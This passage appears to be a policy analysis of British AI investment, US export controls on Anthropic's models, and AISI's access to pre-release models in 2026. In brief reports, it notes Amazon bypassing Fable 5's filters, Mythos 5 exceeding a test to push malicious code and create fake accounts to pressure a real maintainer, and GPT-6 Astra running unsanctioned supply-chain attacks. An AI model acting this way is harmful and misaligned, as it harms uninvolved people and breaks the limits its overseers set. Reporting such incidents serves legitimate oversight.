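Quartz (2026), citing a source who spoke to CNBC, reported that OpenAI had wanted about half of the Norwegian site. OpenAI now plans to get the computing through Microsoft instead. According to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*, OpenAI told CNBC that this was financially more attractive because it had already promised to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Renting from Microsoft would count towards that commitment, whereas a lease with Nscale would be a new liability.

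The same reasoning would apply to Britain. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Companies in that position tend to avoid new long-term obligations. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI's worries about energy and copyright were real but unlikely to be the only reasons for its caution, which was unsurprising given the coming share sale.

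Conditions in Britain still mattered, because OpenAI found another way to use Norwegian capacity but had announced no restart of Stargate UK by December 2026. Most plausibly, OpenAI was trimming its commitments everywhere, and expensive power and the lack of a signed contract made the British project easy to drop. OpenAI calls this a pause and was still talking to Nscale in April, though some accounts say it withdrew altogether.

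### Copyright, not safety

OpenAI named copyright as the regulation at issue. AI developers train models on enormous quantities of text, much of it under copyright, and the government had favoured a legal exception letting them use such works unless the owner opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected a broad exception, and musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against it. Ministers withdrew the proposal in March 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI paused Stargate UK.

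The legal link is fairly weak, although the timing suggests a connection. Stargate UK was meant to run models that OpenAI had already trained elsewhere, and ministers had accepted that Britain was unlikely to attract the huge data centres used to train frontier models. A rule about copying works in Britain to train a model would therefore barely affect Stargate UK. OpenAI might reasonably fear a broader rule covering any model offered in Britain, wherever it was trained, but that rule would apply to its British sales with or without a British data centre.

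Lord Clement-Jones called the appeal to regulation "laughable", because developers face similar copyright disputes in the rest of Europe. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes thought the real problem was uncertainty and wanted an AI bill to end it. Around the same time, according to Quartz, OpenAI signed up for a new London office with room for more than 500 people; it then employed about 200 in the city. An office carries fewer risks than a data centre, but OpenAI clearly had no general objection to working under British law.

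OpenAI did not mention a law on the safety of frontier models in its statement or its comments to Politico. No such law existed, and Holmes did not expect ministers to include one in the following month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. The pause is therefore evidence that a company will publicly link investment to regulation, but it gives little indication of how OpenAI would react to the frontier AI bill.

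### Loughton: a customer, a contract and no power

Loughton should have fared better than Stargate UK, since Microsoft had agreed to rent the capacity. Nscale first planned to open the site by the end of 2026, then postponed the opening to 2027 while it waited for newer Nvidia chips and full planning approval. Pratty (2026) reports in *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* that Nscale learned in July 2026 that a 90-megawatt grid connection would not be ready for that opening either. It began talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian fuel-cell maker, about generating electricity on the site.

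By October the expected date for the connection had slipped to the 2030s. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that Microsoft ended its agreement that month. Nscale blamed a London-wide grid problem and said it remained committed to the site. Microsoft declined to comment.

The grid delay is enough to explain Microsoft's decision. No customer would want to wait until the 2030s for chips designed in the mid-2020s, and Microsoft kept its contracts with Nscale in Norway, Portugal and the United States. The timing might suggest retaliation, because the CMA proposed tighter oversight of Microsoft's software in the same month. But retaliation would have worked only if someone in government noticed the connection, and Microsoft has not suggested one in public.

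Developers can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but a British grid connection takes three to eight years, according to The Next Web. Between November 2024 and June 2025, demand in the connection queue rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts. The energy regulator Ofgem attributes at least 80 gigawatts of that to data centres, about forty times the capacity of all those now operating in Britain. Most of these projects will surely never be built, so large is the queue, but they can still delay the ones that would be.

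Ofgem therefore proposed in July 2026 to charge large data-centre projects a fee of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection. Developers would get the money back once the site had power and lose it if they left the queue early. A 90-megawatt project like Loughton would have to pay between £21 million and £64 million. The fee is meant to deter speculation in grid capacity, but it would also help ministers judge which projects are serious, because paying it shows more commitment than announcing a project.

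### Lanarkshire's missing electricity

The developers of the Lanarkshire site in Scotland planned to avoid the queue by generating their own power. Ministers told Parliament that on-site renewable energy would run up to 500 megawatts of computing (UK Parliament, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone*). DataVita, a British company, would deliver the project with CoreWeave.

Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* reports that the Guardian's investigation concluded that the development had misrepresented these plans. According to The Digital Sovereignty Brief, DataVita held roughly a tenth of the land it needed, and both the company and the government now accept that the site will need a grid connection, for which waits run to eight or ten years. Ministers had told Parliament that the developers had "committed" £540 million to the local community, but the Guardian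 found that this money depended on the project's future revenue.

The planned solar panels and wind turbines would also generate too little electricity for 500 megawatts of computing, even if the developers had the land for them. The plan called for 400 megawatts of solar panels and 800 megawatts of wind turbines, Morning Star reports. Those figures are maximum outputs. Over a year, solar panels in Britain average about a tenth of their maximum, and onshore wind turbines a little over a quarter. Together they would average perhaps 250 to 300 megawatts, and on a still winter night they would produce almost nothing.

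The UK government later said that work was well under way and that Lanarkshire was on track to be among the first growth zones to receive advanced chips. This may be true, since a first batch of chips needs only a fraction of the power the finished site would need. CoreWeave could end up with a useful data centre that is much smaller than the one ministers announced.

Smaller schemes are going ahead where power is available. Nscale is working with BT and Nvidia to install up to 14 megawatts of computing at three existing BT sites. It is also spending €695 million in Portugal to supply Microsoft with 66,000 accelerators, more than it had promised for the whole of Britain.

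### How much a minister has to lose

In the bargaining test, p is how much a law raises the chance of a loss. For an investment, p cannot be greater than the chance that the company would have invested without the law. If a data centre would be worth £500 million to Britain but the company had only a 20% chance of building it, a law that stopped the project would cost Britain £100 million in expectation. If a data centre of the same value had a 90% chance of being built and the law reduced that to 60%, the expected loss would be £150 million, even though the company would still probably build it. So a minister has more reason to worry about a small effect on Microsoft's main programme than about the complete loss of something like Stargate UK.

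The value to Britain is also much smaller than the announced sum. Loughton would have created 250 permanent jobs for £2 billion of investment, or one for every £8 million, and much of the money would have gone to Nvidia for chips. Britain would have gained some tax revenue and local computing capacity, but that capacity was for Microsoft's cloud, so it would have made British customers more dependent on an American provider.

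McCluggage thought OpenAI's pause might be partly a way of pressing ministers for clearer support. If so, it was also a poor way to apply pressure. Drezner argues that coercion works best with a clear demand, but OpenAI asked only for "the right conditions". Ministers could not tell whether a new copyright exception or cheaper electricity would bring the project back. Once OpenAI had paused, it had little left to withhold, so a government that introduced a frontier AI bill now would risk only the chance of a restart.

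Investors have the most leverage after they have decided to build but before they have spent the money. Their leverage then declines because they can't move the building, a pattern economists call the "obsolescing bargain". Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, used the same fact to reassure MPs in February 2026: "The infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). But owners can still decline to replace ageing chips, so they regain some leverage every few years.

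### What investors asked for

Milward and CoreWeave's Ben Richardson told the committee that the Tech Prosperity Deal had helped their investments. Milward added that other aspects of Britain's investment climate were perhaps more effective at unlocking money. Richardson wanted confidence that the government would keep supporting a 15-year investment. Washington had suspended the deal two months earlier, and both said their companies would continue regardless. This is good evidence that American companies do not automatically stop investing when their government quarrels with Britain, although executives speaking to MPs would want to sound dependable.

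Microsoft had said the size of its pledged investment depended "in no small measure" on government work to reform planning, increase electricity capacity and foster "a more stable and open regulatory environment". A minister could take that as a warning against new rules. But when an MP asked Milward about American pressure on British digital laws, he replied that Microsoft had long argued for stronger regulation and had written a draft AI bill. Microsoft probably drafted a bill it could easily comply with, perhaps more easily than its smaller rivals could. Even so, having written one, it would find it hard to argue that an AI law of any kind was a reason to leave.

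In March 2026, Britain twice went against American companies' wishes while still hoping for their money. The government dropped the copyright exception before OpenAI paused Stargate UK, and the CMA announced its investigation of Microsoft's business software when most of the company's $30 billion investment was still to come. Microsoft promised in *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) to make its cloud changes promptly and to give the regulator the information it needed.

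British musicians, publishers and news organisations stood to lose from the copyright exception that developers wanted, and they campaigned against it, so granting it would have damaged ministers politically. No comparable group of voters or businesses would lose money without a law on frontier AI. Ministers could delay one to please an investor, and few people outside the field would complain. An investment threat too weak to win a copyright exception might therefore still be enough to hold up a safety law.

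## June and July 2026: Washington withholds new models

On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. British customers lost models they were already using, which did not happen when American companies paused or abandoned British data centres that year. The controls lasted 18 days. Before they ended, OpenAI had agreed to hold back its own new models, the GPT-5.6 series, at the administration's request.

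### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has filters that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

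Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then bypassed some of Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with senior officials. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other models already on sale could find them too. Officials were not persuaded. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that one official told Politico export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

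Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21pm in Washington (10:21pm in Britain). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, quotes its main sentence. Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to any destination in the world or any foreign person anywhere. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

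The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes, but the shutdown took longer. Willison (2026), a programmer who ran a script to see when Fable 5 would stop answering, lost access at 9:59pm (2:59am on Saturday in Britain), four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

### Why the department needed no new rule

American export regulations usually apply to everyone who sells a listed item, and the Commerce Department has to publish a rule to change the list. But the regulations also let the department tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments, and the letter can take effect as soon as the company receives it. Just Security notes that officials have used such letters fairly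 regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By comparison, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 gave most companies four months to comply.

The letter to Anthropic cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other comes from a regulation against diverting American technology to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about diversion, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

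Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. The diffusion rule had controlled model weights but not the use of a model over the internet. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software on a remote server was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the department lacked it.

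In the government's favor, Lawfare points out that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might count. But the letter restricted the models as a whole. An essay in the Harvard Law Review observes that it did not mention particular answers or identify the controlled items they would help anyone develop or use.

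Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned in a letter whether the department had gone through the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies a technology as "emerging" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending when the controls ended.

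These doubts look serious, but they did not help anyone who had lost access. Anthropic complied the same evening, though it publicly disagreed with the order. It would have risked prosecution if it had ignored the order and then lost in court, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A legally weak order can therefore cut off British customers for as long as the supplier chooses to obey it rather than challenge it.

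### Why Anthropic could not screen by nationality

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The letter covered deemed exports, so it barred access for a British engineer in San Francisco as well as a hospital in Leeds, and for Anthropic's foreign employees.

An online service can estimate where its users are from their internet addresses and billing details, but neither shows their citizenship. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It might have been able to check individual subscribers' passports over several weeks. Business customers were harder to check because many of them connect their own software to the model. Their requests come from a company account, and Anthropic doesn't know which employee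 or customer made each one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the restriction could also cover automated agents and internal tools with a model built in. An American bank with a single Indian programmer might have had to rebuild its access controls before it could use Fable 5 again.

Anthropic therefore switched off both models for Americans too. An order that applied only to people in Britain would have been much easier to obey. The company could have blocked British internet addresses and billing accounts within hours and kept serving everyone else, though some British users would have got round the block. Much of the harm the June order did to the American side came from its breadth, so an order against one country might not do as much.

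### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

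All the organisations on the list were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). For the next four days, a British citizen working for an approved American company could use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in the company's software, but British companies could not use it to check their own. The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

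The administration won several concessions from Anthropic. The company trained a new filter to stop the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says the filter works in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The British government had no part in the negotiations, which left British users with a slightly more restrictive product.

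The administration seems to have been aiming at Anthropic all along. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relays a report that officials originally wanted the company to withdraw the models altogether while they assessed them, and did not mean to target Britain or Europe. Officials had few ways to force a withdrawal other than export law. An executive order of 2 June had set up government testing of new models, but only for developers who volunteered. Export law let officials restrict foreigners' access, and because the company could not tell foreigners from Americans, they could use it to stop access in the United States too.

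The British law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), connects the order with an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why they soon asked OpenAI to limit its models too.

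### OpenAI and the twenty partners

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, after showing the government the models' capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who they were. The Digital Sovereignty Brief puts the number of partners at roughly twenty. The Commerce Department cleared the models on 8 July after its testing centre, CAISI, examined them further, and OpenAI released them to everyone the next day.

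This time the administration used a request rather than a licence requirement. A request gives customers no order to challenge in court. A company can in theory refuse one, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, so refusing would have been risky. OpenAI said it was complying because this was the best route to a wide release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

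OpenAI did not name the partners in its announcement. The Commons science committee described them in July as American companies and organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. There is no public sign that any British company or government body was among them.

| Model | Restriction | Who could use it meanwhile | When the restriction ended |
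|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Licence requirement from 12 June | No customers | Controls lifted 30 June, on sale again 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Licence requirement from 12 June | Approved American organisations, from 26 June | Controls lifted 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Government request on release, 26 June | About 20 partners | Cleared 8 July, on sale 9 July |

### What Britain lost

Bracy reports that Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, said British companies had been testing Anthropic's model and British hospitals had been piloting it. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* goes further and describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work, but it does not name any of them. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, which is enough time to start a trial or change a setting in a program,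 but hardly enough for a hospital to make an essential service depend on the model.

British customers could also fall back on Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 45.7%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. That is roughly the difference between a new model and its predecessor. With GPT-5.6, British customers waited 13 days for an improvement but didn't lose anything they already had.

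Security teams had more reason to complain, because attackers could keep working while defenders waited for a licence. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls on Anthropic. They argued that its models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that Chinese models anyone could download were only months behind. If they were right, the controls achieved little, but defenders who could use other models also lost less than the protests suggested.

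The letter of 12 June affected the British state through AISI, which had tested both Anthropic models before their release. The letter made no exception for allied governments, so its terms covered AISI's foreign testers. Chatham House argues that restricting access for safety institutes outside the United States weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared emergency. AISI's access came into question again in September, when Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5.1, without British pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

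The two restrictions overlapped from 26 June until Fable 5 returned on 1 July. During those days, a British company that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would not have had access to OpenAI's newest models either.

### The British response

Downing Street officials spent the weekend after the letter asking the White House to exempt Britain. The Next Web reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. According to City AM, American officials thought the restrictions were more likely to be relaxed worldwide than just for allies.

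Keir Starmer, then prime minister, met Trump and the other G7 leaders in France that week. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, describes talks there about giving advanced models to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The first partners Lutnick approved, ten days later, were all American, and British users regained Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else. Perhaps the allies' complaints encouraged the administration to settle quickly, but Anthropic attributes the outcome to its new safeguards and its work with American officials.

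Britain's status as a close ally had no visible effect on its access to the new models. Unlike the diffusion rule, the letter to Anthropic did not distinguish between countries, so a user in London was in the same legal position as one in Beijing.

In public, ministers treated the shutdown as a matter of national sovereignty. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the world's most advanced AI had been cut off for everyone in Britain "by a decision taken in another country" (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). He used the shutdown to argue for building more AI capability at home. Fortune reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, drew a similar conclusion but blamed nobody, saying countries would be at fault only if they accepted the situation and did not diversify.

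The House of Lords discussed the shutdown on 16 June, and Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records several attempts to turn the conversation to regulation. One peer asked for "red lines" for AI systems in the promised AI bill. Another said AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before their launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. That peer wanted AISI to have the legal power to delay or stop a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but did not comment on its findings. She said existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks in their own sectors.

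That was already the government's policy, and she did not mention how Washington might react to a British law, so her answer is not evidence that the government was holding back in anticipation of that reaction. British testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch but had no power to delay it, whereas American officials got it taken off the market three days after its launch, using a law written with other technologies in mind.

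A third peer thought his colleagues were overreacting. He saw no hidden agenda, because the Americans had used the legislation available to them to act on a security flaw, and American companies had lost access to the models too. On the evidence so far, he was right about the motive. Mishcon de Reya argues that motive makes little difference to a customer, because a legal or political dispute inside the United States can interrupt a service in Britain even if nobody in Washington is hostile to Britain.

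### Faster than a chip embargo

Controls on chips depend on tracking physical goods. The R Street Institute explains that officials can track hardware by serial number and check where it ends up, which they cannot do with software. The American government does not need to track a hosted model across a border, because it can order the supplier to restrict access.

If the United States had stopped all deliveries of accelerators to Britain for the same 18 days, Britain would have gone without about 5% of a year's supply, assuming steady deliveries. Much of that would have arrived later, and few people outside the industry would have noticed. An embargo would have to last for many months before British companies fell seriously behind, which would leave time to negotiate, buy second-hand machines or ration the existing supply.

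Losing a hosted model reverses this pattern. Users lose the whole service immediately and get it back as soon as the supplier restores it. This does much more harm in the first week than a chip embargo, but a short interruption does less lasting damage because no data centre has gone unbuilt. A government can therefore impose a model cut-off quickly and end it just as quickly if the pressure works or the harm at home becomes too great. That makes a brief interruption a more credible threat than an embargo that would take a year to hurt.

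They are also easier to prepare for. A company can arrange in advance for its software to switch to an older model, or to one it has downloaded and runs itself.

### What a minister should conclude

In June, a single US cabinet member shut other countries out of two American models by letter, without a vote in Congress or a published rule. He accepted that American businesses as well as allies would lose service, so British ministers can no longer assume that such losses will prevent a cut-off.

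But the order does not show that Washington would cut Britain off for regulating AI. The administration made no demand of Britain and did not mention British law. Only the risk that a British law would add matters for the bargaining test, and the order provides little direct evidence about that risk.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that before June a minister put the chance of a long and complete cut-off at 1% if Britain did nothing and 2% if it passed a frontier AI law. After June, the minister raises these to 10% and 12%. The overall risk is much higher, but the law now adds two percentage points instead of one. If a complete cut-off would cost £30 billion, the expected cost of passing the law rises from £0.3 billion to £0.6 billion, still well below the £2 billion of harm the law would prevent. On these figures, the minister should look for other suppliers and still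 pass the law.

Suppose the minister concludes from the events of June that an administration this willing to act would also punish regulation, and puts the chance of a cut-off after a new law at 20% instead of 12%. The law then adds ten percentage points to the risk and £3 billion to the expected cost, which is enough for the minister to drop it. A minister who drops the law and one who passes it have seen the same events, but disagree about whether an administration that cut off its allies for security reasons would also do so to win an argument about regulation.

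If six months without the newest models would cost Britain £3 billion, as assumed earlier, 18 days would cost about £0.3 billion. A law would still be worth passing even if it were certain to provoke one interruption of that length. The June order could deter ministers only if they expected the next one to last much longer or to cover older models as well.

Washington might find it harder to use this power against British regulation. The US regulation Lutnick cited concerns diversion to hostile military intelligence, and a disagreement with London over testing requirements would fit it even less well than a weakness in Fable 5's filters did. Anthropic, the security experts and members of both parties in Congress all questioned the June order, even though many people took the security concern behind it seriously. They would probably object more strongly to an order that deprived American companies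 of British customers because of a British law.

A minister worried about retaliation could answer that the objections to the June order did not prevent it, and that an order confined to Britain would spare the American customers whose complaints carried most weight. Lutnick had also left open the possibility of changing which organisations could use Mythos 5. On balance, the June order was strong evidence that American security decisions can interrupt British access without warning, but weak evidence that a British law would provoke such a decision. Still, it gave ministers who already suspected that Washington would retaliate a recent example of how it could, and that example may have influenced them more than the likelihood of retaliation justified.

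The episodes also weakened any American objection on principle to a British law on pre-release testing. The US administration had mostly opposed AI regulation, but it was now asking developers to show it new models before release and delaying those that worried it. A British minister could cite its treatment of GPT-5.6 in response.

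## September and October 2026: British testers lose and regain early access

Any British law requiring models to be tested before release would depend on testers having access to them. AISI, which tests models for the British government, did not get early access to one of Anthropic's new models in September 2026. The White House then reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold other new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. It dropped the request within three weeks, but ministers had learned that the US government could interrupt British testing without issuing an order.

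### How AISI gets its models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it has no legal right to access them. Each developer decides what to share, and the 2025 memoranda did not change that.

AISI needs early access to models without their usual safeguards. Released models have filters that block many dangerous requests, so a tester with an ordinary account would partly be measuring the filters. In the cyber tests it published in late 2026, AISI used versions with those filters switched off, which the public cannot get. A developer can therefore limit British testing by sharing a model late or by sharing only the filtered version.

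Developers get expert help in return. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. Developers also get outside evidence to show customers and governments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, has sections on AISI's evaluations of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and its monitorability (how easily overseers can spot misbehaviour).

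The drawback for developers is that the AI Security Institute (AISI) may publish results they dislike. On 28 September, its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cyber exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Six weeks later AISI was testing OpenAI's next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release, so OpenAI, at least, seems to think AISI's help is worth some bad publicity.

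### A model for Americans only

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Like Mythos 5, it is a less restricted version of a publicly sold model, in this case Fable 5.1, and Anthropic offers it only to approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations, according to TechSpot. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use it for now. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

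AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) says that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, and that similar American organisations did receive the model. Other American developers were still sharing their models with AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September.

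The Financial Times reported that unnamed British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a related fear that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of an incident at AISI in July. During a cyber test, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and tried to attack real people. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no harm, and AISI has since tightened its security, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). A developer might well hesitate to send AISI a newer model with few safeguards after that. But Anthropic did not link the two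 events, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) points out, and OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra with AISI after the incident.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico offered a different explanation. It reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy.

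All the sources for the story are anonymous. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not respond to Politico or Bloomberg. The request was probably real, because there were three sources, including an official from each government, but its exact wording and date remain unknown.

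The senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes sense, because whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws can start repairing them sooner. The official also said that American review came first for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Neither reason concerns British regulation, and nobody reported a demand that Britain change a law. On this evidence, Washington was giving itself priority, not trying to coerce Britain.

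Early British access to GPT-6 Astra is compatible with such a policy if American testers had finished with the model first. Alternatively, the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but both Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic's announcement had mentioned coordination with the US government, so the request is the most likely reason that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. On 22 September, two days before the Politico story, the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had refused AISI a model. The evidence for this second refusal is thinner than for Mythos 5.1, since neither company would confirm what it had withheld.

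Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, but the explanation for the loss comes from anonymous sources.

### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, that the administration had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's account that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied privately, and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but Politico and Reuters both described a request.

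Narayan confirmed the outcome in his own name the next day. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and that he was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He gave some of the credit to a recent AI summit, known as the King Charles summit, for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

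No American official confirmed the change on the record at the time. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters. The only named source for the reversal was therefore a minister, who had an obvious interest in announcing a success.

### What AISI has tested since

AISI's later work supports Narayan's claim, at least for OpenAI. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI ran cyber tests on the then-unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, four days after the tests ended.

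| Model | Date in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Released 1 September | No | Acknowledged by AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released 3 September | Yes | AISI and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Released 22 September | Unconfirmed | Press reports of the White House request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | System card 17 November | Yes, from 10 November at the latest | AISI |

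OpenAI is a weak test of the reversal because it had shared GPT-6 Astra even in September, and Anthropic would be a better one. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the AI Security Institute covers only OpenAI's models and says it expects to test models from other laboratories in future. It does not say whether Anthropic has resumed early sharing.

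The November dates also show that an "America first" rule can end British pre-release testing through delay, without forbidding it. AISI's test required GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a simulated company network, which took a median of 15.4 hours. AISI completed 12 runs, which at that length would take about 185 hours one after another. That is nearly twice the 96 hours in four days, so AISI must have done several at once. If American officials had kept the model to themselves for one more week, and OpenAI had not moved its launch, the British tests would have begun on the day the system card came out.

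### Evidence a regulator cannot do without

If a British law required extra security for any model that could break into a well-defended network unaided, the regulator would need to know which models could do so. AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, was built to test for almost exactly this ability. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on sale in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

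A regulator able to test the July model but not the later two would have concluded that OpenAI's models fell below the legal threshold, and by early September that would have been wrong. It would have had the same trouble writing the law, because setting a sensible threshold requires knowing what current models can do, and whoever controls access to the models controls much of the evidence a regulator needs.

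The regulator could look for that evidence elsewhere. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, so the British government would have had some warning without AISI. But a law that relied on developers to report crossing a threshold would work least well for a developer that wanted to avoid the consequences. The regulator could also test models after release, but by then the safeguards would be on and the model would already be in use. Post-release testing would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which no British organisation could obtain.

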